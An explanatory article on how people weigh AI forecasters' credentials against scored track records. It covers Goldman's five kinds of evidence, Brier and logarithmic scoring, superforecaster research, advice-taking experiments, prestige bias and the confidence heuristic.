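# How audiences weigh credentials against scored track records when judging AI forecasters

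## What is a credential, and what is a scored track record?

AI forecasters are people and groups who forecast how artificial intelligence will develop and what effects it will have. Few of the governments, companies and ordinary readers who rely on them can check the reasoning behind a forecast, so they judge the forecaster instead, mainly by credentials and scored track records. A credential is a mark of status or training, such as a degree, post, prize or employer, that suggests competence but doesn't measure forecasting accuracy. A scored track record is a set of dated forecasts graded by a fixed rule after the outcomes are known. Researchers call trust based on status "presumed credibility" and trust based on accuracy the listener has seen "experienced credibility".

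Forecasts differ on when AI will match human ability across the board, a point often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. On Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts, the median date in early 2026 was about 2033. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collected these dates for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The independent writer Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped.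 Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he also found that superforecasters, people selected for their top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, had expected slower progress than AI experts had.

The most senior people in AI contradict each other, so seniority does not settle whose forecast to believe. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has called Amodei "deluded". In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock similarly noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that this disagreement made it unclear to Tetlock what the word "expert" meant.

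### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the listener's problem its standard form. A novice hears two putative experts contradict each other and has no opinions in the field confident enough to decide between them. The novice will not become an expert before having to choose. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that could still justify trusting one more than the other:

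1. the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from other putative experts;
3. appraisals of the two by other experts, including those that stand behind formal credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their past track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether they are true. But a novice can still watch how two experts respond to each other. If one has an answer to every point and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first has greater mastery. Goldman warns that quick and smooth replies are much weaker evidence, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing the subject.

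Agreement looks stronger, and Goldman used a short piece of probability theory to show when it is worthless. Suppose expert X believes some hypothesis, and X is twice as likely to believe it when it is true as when it is false. A novice who began at even odds should move to two to one. Now a second expert, Y, agrees. The extra evidence in Y's agreement is the ratio

P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false).

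If Y reasons independently and is as reliable as X, the ratio is 2 and the odds rise to four to one. If Y follows X 90% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and the odds stay at two to one, even with a thousand such followers. So a novice learns little from counting experts without some idea of how each one came to the view.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts. Established authorities certify a trainee when they judge that the trainee has mastered the methods and accepts the basic facts they consider fundamental. A degree therefore deserves only as much weight as the certifiers' competence supports, and it covers only what they examined. The Turing Award committee, for example, assesses contributions to computer science and does not grade the winner's forecasts.

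An expert's interests are often among the easier things for an outsider to find out. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Knowing two experts' interests helps an outsider choose between them only when their stakes are plainly unequal, which is rare among AI forecasters. Amodei runs a company whose value depends on rapid progress, and LeCun has a new company, AMI Labs. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms forecasting the earliest dates are often the ones investing most, so their spending is poor independent confirmation of their forecasts.

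Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence. He argues that even someone who knows nothing of a field can grade some past answers in it, because a statement that only specialists can assess at first may later be one that anyone can check. Only a specialist can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to check. An expert who keeps making such statements and turning out right must have some knowledge or method that others lack, and a novice can infer this without learning the method. If people with a proven record train or vouch for others, the novice has some reason to trust those others too, so a credential can rest indirectly on a track record.

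Goldman conceded that novices can rarely obtain an expert's track record. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. The problem is worse for AGI because, as Sarma and colleagues note, no expert can have a track record on an unprecedented event. Existing records cover narrower, nearer-term questions.

### From a prediction to a score

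Another person can grade a prediction when it has a question with a date, written criteria for settling that question, a probability, and an outcome. In the US intelligence tournament that produced the first superforecasters, for example, forecasters gave a probability from 0% to 100% that Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose a confidence vote or otherwise leave office before 1 January 2012. A question whose outcome has been settled under its criteria is called a resolved question.

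"AGI is a few years away" is hard to score because the date is loose, there is no probability, and people mean different things by AGI. AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", according to Sarma and colleagues. Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate who chairs Google DeepMind, has shortened his estimate from 5–10 years to 3–5 and, in October 2026, to 2–3. His bar for AGI is unusually high. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), he wants a system that could work out Einstein's 1905 papers without prompting, given only the science known before 1901. Metaculus has to write criteria that somebody can check, and these set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, which probably makes its dates earlier than those in surveys.

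The wording of the criteria can decide how a question resolves. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. The result still awaits formal validation, which could take several years, according to Todd. A forecasting question that required only a published solution could have resolved "yes" that month, while one that required validation would have stayed open.

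Public predictions most often lack a stated probability. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that marks well-known predictions as hit or missed. By September 2026 it had settled five, including Geoffrey Hinton's on radiologists and Elon Musk's on AI smarter than any human, and counted one hit. The predictions came without probabilities, so the tally counts a hunch the same as a certainty. The site also picks what it calls the loudest predictions, which are hardly a fair sample of what anyone believes.

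### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The most common grade for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the figure for any yes-or-no question. Both versions are still in use, so published scores may not be directly comparable.

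Suppose that two forecasters answer the same three questions, which resolve yes, yes and no.

| Outcome | A says | A's squared gap | B says | B's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 100% | 0 |
| Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 100% | 0 |
| No | 60% | 0.36 | 100% | 1 |
| **Mean** | | **0.163** | | **0.333** |

Each leaned the right way on two questions out of three, so a hit-or-miss tally would rank them equal. The Brier score puts A well ahead, and it puts B behind someone who says 50% every time. (Three questions are far too few to tell skill from luck.)

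Why square the gap? Brier worried that forecasters would start "playing the system", stating whatever figure scored best in place of what they thought. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster really believes and *q* the one they state. The score they should expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²
= *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't change the first term in the second line. The second term is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.30, which is worse, if they say 100%. The formula is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state their true probability. The plain gap, without the square, is not a proper scoring rule, because anyone who thinks an event more likely than not expects their best score from claiming certainty. Scored that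 way, B would beat A in the example above, by 0.333 to 0.367.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the mean of −ln(the probability given to what actually happened), and again lower is better. A scores 0.50 on the three questions. B gave the outcome of the third question no chance at all, so B's score is infinite and no later forecasts can lower it. The difference between the rules is clearest for unlikely events. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027 at 7%. If the September 2026 solution holds up, that forecast, treated as a yes-or-no question, scores 0.86 under Brier and 2.66 under the logarithmic rule. A forecast of 1% would score 0.98 and 4.61. The two Brier scores are close even though Todd thought the event seven times as likely. The choice of rule therefore matters for AI forecasting, which involves many unlikely events with large consequences.

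### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events they call 70% likely occur. Political experts in Tetlock's early research were poorly calibrated. He told the interview programme Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90% confident, the events happened roughly 70% of the time. Brier published a similar check of 85 rain forecasts in 1950. It rained half the time when the forecasters had said 80% or more.

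Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. In Brier's example of ten such days, the constant forecast scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, while the actual forecasters, who had picked out most of the wet days, scored better, at 0.19. The score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones, so a track record needs to include it as well as a calibration chart.

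### Where superforecasters came from

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the US intelligence services, began a forecasting tournament. Its programme page, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, gives the aim as improving intelligence forecasts by developing new ways to draw out, weight and combine many people's judgments. Five university-based groups competed on the same accuracy measure. One was the Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers.

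*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the project, which began with 2,246 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree. At the end of the first year the researchers put the 60 best performers, the top 2%, in five teams of twelve and called them superforecasters. Their scores did not slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if they had been due to luck. On questions open for at least a month, the superforecasters' mean score on the doubled scale was 0.25 for forecasts made in the first week, against about 0.4 for ordinary teams, and 0.07 against 0.16 for forecasts made in the last week. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their accuracy held up for two years in a row, over hundreds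 of questions.

These results show that a past score can predict a later one, as it must for a track record to be worth consulting. They are weaker evidence of talent, because the superforecasters worked together and made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Their scores therefore also reflect good teammates and a great deal of effort. Skilled forecasters can also do badly on a single question. Most forecasters thought a question about deadly clashes at sea was unlikely to resolve "yes", but it did in December 2011, when a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

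IARPA (2017) later announced the release of the project's data, millions of forecasts made over four years. It highlighted, among other findings, that the average forecast of the historically most accurate forecasters beats the forecasts of individuals.

### The kinds of AI forecaster

| Kind | Example | Signal a listener usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Amodei, Hassabis | Post and employer, with a financial interest attached |
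| Prizewinning scientists | LeCun, Hinton | Prize and reputation in research |
| AI researchers in surveys | Authors at leading conferences | Publications, and agreement in numbers |
| Superforecasters | Top scorers in the Good Judgment Project | Scored record, mostly on short-run geopolitics |
| Forecasting platforms | Metaculus | Scored record of a crowd on resolved questions |
| Research organisations | Epoch AI, METR | Published data and methods |
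| Independent researchers | Daniel Kokotajlo, Todd | Dated public predictions that readers can check later |

The table's rows overlap. Hassabis belongs in the first two, and anyone in the table can acquire a scored record by answering questions whose answers can later be checked. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same dated questions about AI. One question is what score AI will reach by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics.

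Independent researchers often have a looser kind of record. Kokotajlo's reputation owes much to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI progress that he published in 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sorted its claims and found that the technical ones, such as chatbots growing into agents, had held up, while the political and cultural ones mostly had not. That is more evidence of foresight than most credentials provide. But Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for the individual claims, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for the story, and a reader who wants to grade it must decide which sentences count as predictions.

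"Superforecaster" has itself become something of a credential. People earned the title through scored forecasts on subjects like elections and border clashes, with questions that stayed open for about 100 days on average. A listener who gives weight to the title when judging an AGI forecast is treating measured skill in one field as a sign of skill in another, much as they might with a Nobel Prize.

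AI forecasting systems, which can make forecasts on any subject, now have scored records too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best systems with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. The professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

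## When people see both status and accuracy, which do they follow?

When people have just seen how accurate an adviser is, they mostly follow the accuracy. Status then makes little measurable difference to students, but professionals still give it weight. People who cannot see a record rely on other signs, such as the adviser's standing or how often the adviser agrees with them. The evidence comes from laboratory tasks like forecasting share prices and answering quiz questions. None of the experiments used forecasts about AI, so applying the results to AI forecasters takes some extrapolation.

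### How an advice experiment works

Psychologists study advice with a procedure called the judge-advisor system. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice, and then estimates again. If the experimenter keeps the advice the same but changes what participants know about the adviser, any difference in how much they change their estimates must come from that knowledge.

The usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

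weight of advice = |revised estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a student expects a share to cost 10 lira next week, sees a forecast of 12, and settles on 10.50. The student moved 0.50 lira when the forecast was 2 lira away, so the weight is 0.50 ÷ 2 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the student ignored the advice, and 1 means the student adopted it. The advice-shift is the same ratio without the absolute values, so it also shows the direction of the move. A student who instead went down to 9.50 would still have a weight of 0.25, but an advice-shift of −0.25.

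How much weight does good advice deserve? If the listener and the adviser make independent errors and neither leans systematically high or low, the blend of their estimates has the smallest expected squared error when

weight = (listener's typical error)² ÷ [(listener's typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

An adviser who is as accurate as the listener deserves a weight of 0.5, and one whose errors are half as large deserves 0.8. People usually give less. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people discount advice relative to their own opinion, which researchers call egocentric discounting. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2005) reports that they discount advice more the further it is from what they already think. An AI forecaster who predicts an unusual date for AGI therefore probably starts at a disadvantage with most listeners, however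 good their record.

### Share-price forecasts from an analyst and a taxi driver

*Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (Önkal, Gönül and colleagues, 2017) compared presumed and experienced credibility in four experiments. Participants saw 30 weeks of prices for real companies on the Istanbul stock exchange, without names or dates, and forecast the price in week 31. They then saw an adviser's forecast and could revise their own.

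The first experiment, with 107 business students, tested a track record without any label. One group watched an adviser make 12 forecasts that missed the real price by 2.94% on average. A second group watched an adviser who missed by 14.94% on average. A control group saw the same 12 charts and outcomes with no advice. All three groups then forecast 12 new shares with the help of identical, moderately accurate advice, and never learned how those shares had done. The mean advice-shift was 0.42 after the accurate record and 0.18 both after the poor record and in the control group, so a good record raised the adviser's influence but a bad one did not lower it.

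That result depends on the measure, because the weight of advice did not differ significantly among the three groups (0.44, 0.42 and 0.39). The two measures can diverge only when some people move away from the advice, so the accurate record seems to have affected the direction of the revisions more than their relative size.

The second experiment tested the effect of a source label without a track record on 93 other students. For some, a line on the screen attributed the advice to a well-known financial analyst with extensive knowledge of share-price forecasting. For others, it named a taxi driver, a plausible source in Turkey, where taxi drivers often discuss the markets with passengers. The advice-shift was 0.47 for the analyst, 0.24 for the taxi driver and 0.40 for unlabelled advice. It was clearly larger for the analyst than for the taxi driver, but not significantly larger than for unlabelled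 advice. The difference between the taxi driver and unlabelled advice was borderline (p = 0.07).

Önkal and colleagues suggest that people tend to believe a message until something gives them a reason to doubt it. If so, an expert's title would add little to the trust people already place in an anonymous forecast. Labels can still matter in other comparisons. In a 2009 experiment by some of the same researchers, people preferred forecasts labelled as an expert's to identical ones labelled as a computer's.

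However, the two control groups had very different advice-shifts, 0.18 and 0.40, even though both received unlabelled advice from a source with no record. The first group had just studied 12 charts with their outcomes, which may have made them more confident in their own reading. Alternatively, the signed measure may be erratic in groups of about 30, since the weights of advice were much closer, at 0.39 and 0.43. The finding that a record helps, but a title does not, therefore depends partly on which control group one uses.

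The last two experiments compare the two signals more directly because participants saw both. Each person watched 12 accurate or poor forecasts and then saw one of the two labels beside the new advice. The third experiment had 65 students, and the fourth had 82 professionals from banking, finance, energy and other sectors who regularly give or receive financial advice. The table gives the mean advice-shift in each group, excluding revisions that moved away from the advice or beyond it.

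| Label | Record | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known analyst | Accurate | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Well-known analyst | Poor | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Taxi driver | Accurate | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Taxi driver | Poor | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The students followed the record. An accurate record added 0.31 to the advice-shift when the source was an analyst, and 0.15 when it was a taxi driver. The label had no significant effect, although among sources with accurate records, the advice-shift was still 0.15 higher for the analyst than for the taxi driver. With only 15 to 18 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size, so it doesn't show that the students ignored the label.

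The professionals gave the forecaster's label and record about equal weight. An accurate record added 0.09 under either label, and the analyst label added 0.11 with either record. These figures leave out nearly three in ten of the professionals' revisions, but the same two effects appear in the sizes of their revisions across all cases.

Professionals may care more about a title than students do because they are sensitive to their own status, as Önkal and colleagues suggest. Experience may also have taught them that a dozen good share-price forecasts can owe a lot to luck. That would be a sound reason to discount the record, but not to trust the title, since there is little evidence that financial experts forecast share prices better than other people.

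Neither group's behavior fit J. Scott Armstrong's 1980 "seer-sucker" theory, which holds that people follow whoever has the standing of an expert and ignore the record. Nor did anyone punish the analyst for falling short of expectations. Among students, a poor record left the analyst and the taxi driver almost level. Önkal and colleagues add that the theory might still hold when people have no motive to examine a record or when they misremember it.

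The design made the record unusually easy to use. Participants saw it as a chart minutes before they needed it, and it covered the same kind of task. The accurate adviser's errors were also about a fifth of the poor one's. People comparing AI forecasters seldom have any of these advantages. The status label took only a moment to read, so participants may have taken less notice of it. The advisers also gave no reasons for their forecasts, whereas AI forecasters usually argue for theirs at length.

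The students and professionals may even have trusted the record too much. Twelve forecasts are a small sample, and a past record of forecasting share prices can be a very poor guide to later accuracy. Önkal and colleagues therefore recommend withholding track records from people who weigh experts' judgments, unless those records reliably indicate future performance.

### How quickly reputations form

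In three studies, Yaniv and Kleinberger measured how much weight people gave to advice, and in a fourth, how much they would pay for it. In one task, people guessed the years of historical events. People formed opinions of advisers quickly and revised them unevenly. An adviser could probably lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

The first share-price experiment seems to show the opposite, because a good record helped advisers there while a bad one did not hurt them. This may be because, by the signed measure, those students gave an unknown adviser little credit to begin with, so a poor record could not lower it much. A famous AI forecaster has more to lose from a visible error than an unknown forecaster does, but only if listeners notice the error.

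### When nobody reveals the outcomes

Participants in the share-price experiments could judge an adviser's accuracy because they saw how the prices had moved. Someone who hears a forecast of AGI by 2033 may have to judge the forecaster years before the outcome is known.

People may use their own opinion as a stand-in for the missing answer. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, propose that listeners raise their trust in advisers who agree with them and lower it in those who disagree, and do so more strongly when they feel sure of their own answer. This is not as circular as it sounds. Suppose that a listener is right on a proportion *a* of yes-or-no questions, an adviser is right on a proportion *b*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

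P(agreement) = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

A listener who is right 71% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62.6% of questions, and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54.2%. A 20-point gap in accuracy therefore produces a gap of only about 8 points in agreement. The agreement gap shrinks further as the listener's own accuracy falls toward 50%. At 50%, the listener agrees with every adviser half the time, and so can't use agreement to tell which adviser is better. Below 50%, the listener agrees less often with the better adviser. Many people may be close to chance on questions about AI progress, or worse than chance if a popular belief about it is mistaken.

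Independence also matters, as it did in Goldman's analysis of experts who follow one another. An adviser who shares the listener's mistakes will seem reliable. In their second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung found that when advisers' errors were linked to participants' errors and participants didn't learn the correct answers, their stated trust followed agreement rather than accuracy.

People also prefer agreement when they choose whom to ask for advice. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine experiments with 360 people, who got to know two computer-generated advisers and then picked between them. When people answered questions about historical dates without feedback, 63% of their choices went to the adviser who agreed with them more often. When the advisers differed in accuracy instead, people showed no significant preference for the more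 accurate one, choosing that adviser 45% of the time.

When one adviser was accurate and the other agreeable, people without feedback split roughly evenly, with some always choosing the accurate adviser and others always choosing the agreeable one. With feedback, people chose the accurate adviser 83% of the time. That was the largest preference in the series, though it comes from only 31 people.

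Feedback has much less effect when people already hold firm views. In *The Expert and The Charlatan*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2020) asked British participants 11 multiple-choice questions on economic policy and paid them for correct answers. One computerised adviser, the "Expert", gave the academic economists' consensus answer 85% of the time. The other, the "Charlatan", always gave the answer most popular with laypeople in an earlier survey, which was right on six of the 11 questions. Participants knew that one adviser was much more accurate, but not which one.

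Most participants chose the Charlatan, forgoing roughly 40% of what they could have earned. Many did so even after the researchers had explained how the Charlatan picked its answers. When participants later saw the correct answer after every question and could switch advisers, they moved towards the Expert slowly and incompletely. Economic policy may be a better model for AI forecasting than historical dates are, because people bring opinions to both economic policy and AI. However, the paper is preliminary, and it deliberately removed every sign of status, so it cannot show whether a credential would have led more participants to choose the Expert.

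### Advisers who are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would notice an AI assistant that was wrong every time. Students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. On the first four questions, the assistant was always right, right half the time, or never right. On the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer, and the researchers counted how many students switched to its answer.

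In the first experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% gave in to the assistant that had always been right and 61% to the one that had always been wrong. The second experiment didn't reveal the correct answers, and the rates were nearly the same, at 90% for the assistant that had always been right and 89% for the one that had always been wrong.

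These students had been unsure of the fifth answer, which made them easy to sway. The third experiment, with 420 students, therefore used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. Among students who talked with the assistant and learned the outcomes, 67% gave in to the reliable assistant and 21% to the unreliable one. Among those who did not learn the outcomes, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

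The students were partly aware of the errors. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). During the first four conversations, they also resisted its false claims more than the other assistant's true ones. But these doubts had no detectable effect on how they treated the always-wrong assistant's next piece of advice.

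In this strict test, the researchers arranged for each assistant to agree with the student on exactly half of the first four questions, and for the student to be right on exactly half, so agreement gave no clue to the assistant's accuracy. Other tasks offer more clues. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people could tell better advisers from worse ones without feedback, perhaps because some answers are obviously wrong, such as 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution. That kind of clue is less useful for AGI forecasts, because experts disagree about which dates are absurd.

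*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* supports the same conclusion, though its design is looser. In the study, 209 people rated ChatGPT's intelligence after taking advice attributed to it. Their ratings had almost no relation to the accuracy of the advice (a correlation of 0.06).

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared AI assistants with human advisers and gave participants the correct answers throughout. An AI assistant that had been right four times out of four won 90% of the final disagreements, against 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly.

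This result counts against the expectation that a good record makes a human forecaster persuasive. But the record covered only four questions, and the human advisers had to defend assigned answers, often ones they had rejected themselves. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the AI's. Still, unlike the advisers in the share-price experiments, they could give reasons, and a listener who is following a weak argument may pay less attention to the adviser's record.

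People can know that an adviser is more accurate than they are and still rely on it too little. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers, and compared each decision with the best one possible given what the person knew. People adjusted their reliance on advice to suit the adviser, but put too much weight on their own judgment and confidence. Their decisions fell furthest short of the best possible when they had the best advisers. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants their own accuracy and each adviser's, but the errors persisted.

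### Popularity in place of a score

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in 2001 that skilled people attract followers who want to learn from them, so a newcomer who can't judge skill can look for the person with the most followers. On this account, people follow status as a proxy for accuracy, so status should influence them less when they can see accuracy directly, or when the followers couldn't judge skill either.

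Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, tested both predictions on 269 people in groups of up to ten. Each group took a 100-question quiz on topics such as geography and art history. On any question a player could answer alone or copy someone else's answer. "Prestige" was simply the number of times that others had copied a player in the first 40 questions, and the groups differed in what players could see:

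| Groups | What copiers saw in the first 40 questions | Choice of information in the last 60 | What copiers chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Random ID numbers | ID numbers or times copied | No clear preference |
| Prestige | Scores | ID numbers or times copied | Times copied |
| Success | Scores | Scores or times copied | Scores |

Both predictions held. People used popularity when they could not see the scores themselves and the popularity was based on scores that earlier copiers had seen. Given the choice, they preferred scores. The control result of "no clear preference" is less reassuring than it sounds, because the estimate leaned towards the copy counts, which were meaningless, and the uncertainty range only just included indifference.

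Few people used either signal much. Players in the prestige and success groups copied on only about 14% of the later questions, and they did not reliably outscore the control groups. Those who copied more scored higher when the information was good, so most players seem to have copied too little. People in the advice experiments also favored their own opinions.

Habit may also lead people to keep following status. Brand and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which adults relied on how long others had looked at a person's work as often as they relied on scores, although the viewing times were fictional. Scores appeared only in the last set of trials, after participants had learned to use the viewing times. People who have spent years judging AI forecasters by their posts and prizes might be similarly slow to switch to scores when they become available.

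A good record can also give people status that lasts after they stop leading. In a series of MATLAB programming contests, participants could build on each other's entries. People who had led a contest had more influence on what others submitted, even in later contests they never led, according to *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*. The effect remained after the analysis controlled for each entry's quality.

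### When status fills the gap

People can follow status even when a track record is available. In a pilot study in Finland by Brand and colleagues, groups guessed a hidden pattern and could copy other players. Participants relied on popularity least when they could see scores for free. When seeing scores carried a cost, they relied on popularity as much as when it was the only information available.

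Few readers of a news story will look up and grade an AI forecaster's old predictions, but the story usually gives the forecaster's position or prize in its first sentence. So a track record that takes an afternoon to assemble may influence readers little more than no record would.

How well status indicates accuracy depends on how the forecaster gained it. In the quiz, the most popular players deserved their following only where the first people to copy them had seen scores. The three best players in the experiment, who each scored over 90%, happened to be in control groups, where nobody could see how well they were doing, and they were copied only two, three and five times. The size of an AI forecaster's following is therefore some evidence of accuracy if the following began with people who checked earlier forecasts, but much weaker evidence if it began with a research prize.

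It is unclear how well audiences make that distinction. Brand and colleagues also studied volunteer groups in Cornwall, such as chess and rowing clubs, and asked them to nominate a member for a bonus quiz round. The groups chose their best quiz scorers over their most respected members, whose standing in the club had nothing to do with the quiz. But research reviewed in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* found that villagers in Fiji tend to learn from people they see as successful, even on subjects outside the field where those people succeeded. AI research and AI forecasting look much more alike than rowing and general knowledge do, so a listener could easily take a Turing Award as evidence of skill at both.

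## How do confidence and lucky hits affect whom people believe?

Listeners can misjudge a forecaster even when they know how the forecasts turned out. They tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge unless the errors are obvious, and after the event they may treat a probability as if it had been a yes-or-no prediction. They also admire people who correctly predicted something nobody else expected, although these people are often poor forecasters overall. Forecasters who change their minds are even harder to judge, because a change can reflect new evidence, an earlier mistake, or both.

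### The confidence heuristic

Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that various shares would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. According to a Wake Forest University press release about the research, *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 shares and got the same number right, yet two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

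The students thought the more confident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had been right more often. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, a shortcut in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

Overconfidence is hard to spot in a list of results. Suppose two advisers both expected all 24 shares to rise, and 16 did. One gave each share a 67% chance of rising and the other gave each 95%. They had the same number of hits, but their Brier scores, 0.22 and 0.30, show that the more confident adviser did worse. Few people would work out those scores in their heads.

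### What happens when people can see the errors

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested whether people still believe confident advisers more once they know how accurate the advisers are. Participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, then received advice and could revise their guesses. The confident adviser was on average 95% sure that the weight lay in a particular ten-pound range, and the unsure adviser was 30% sure. Accurate advisers of either kind named the right range for five photographs in a row, while inaccurate ones missed it by two to four ranges every time.

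In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each photograph. With this feedback, confidence slightly raised the accurate adviser's credibility rating, from 3.67 to 4.00 out of five, and lowered the inaccurate adviser's by more, from 2.84 to 2.23. In five further rounds without confidence ratings, people gave the accurate adviser's advice a weight of 0.84 and the inaccurate adviser's 0.54. The advisers' earlier confidence did not significantly affect how much weight people gave their advice.

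A weight of 0.54 is high for an adviser who has just been wrong five times in a row. Participants had been told that their adviser had seen full-body pictures, which may have worked like a credential, giving them a reason to trust the adviser despite the record.

The second study, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could find out whether the adviser was right. Some learned it for free, some never learned it, and some could pay one lottery ticket per photograph to find out. A perfect estimate earned two tickets. The table gives the weight of advice.

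| Information on accuracy | Accurate or inaccurate adviser | Confident or unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.82 or 0.53 | 0.72 or 0.63 (not significant) |
| None | 0.77 or 0.79 (not significant) | 0.93 or 0.60 |
| For a price | No significant difference | 0.77 or 0.54 |

Charging for the information was nearly as bad as withholding it. Only 44% of people who could buy it ever did, and people were less likely to check a confident adviser (35%) than an unsure one (53%). People who never paid gave confident advice about twice the weight of unsure advice (0.83 against 0.42), while those who paid at least once treated the two alike. Because people chose whether to buy, the buyers may have been more careful to begin with. But the experimenters assigned the adviser's confidence at random, so confidence probably did discourage checking. An AI forecaster that sounds certain may therefore persuade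 more listeners and lead fewer of them to look up its old forecasts.

These results seem to conflict with Price and Stone's, in which students preferred the overconfident adviser despite having information about accuracy. Sah and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that calibration was harder to work out in the earlier experiments. An adviser who is 95% sure and wrong five times out of five is obviously overconfident, but when an adviser is right two times out of three, a listener has to compare many probabilities with many outcomes to tell. Most AI forecasters' records are like this, with some hits, some misses and no summary score, so even people who have read them may still rely on the confidence heuristic.

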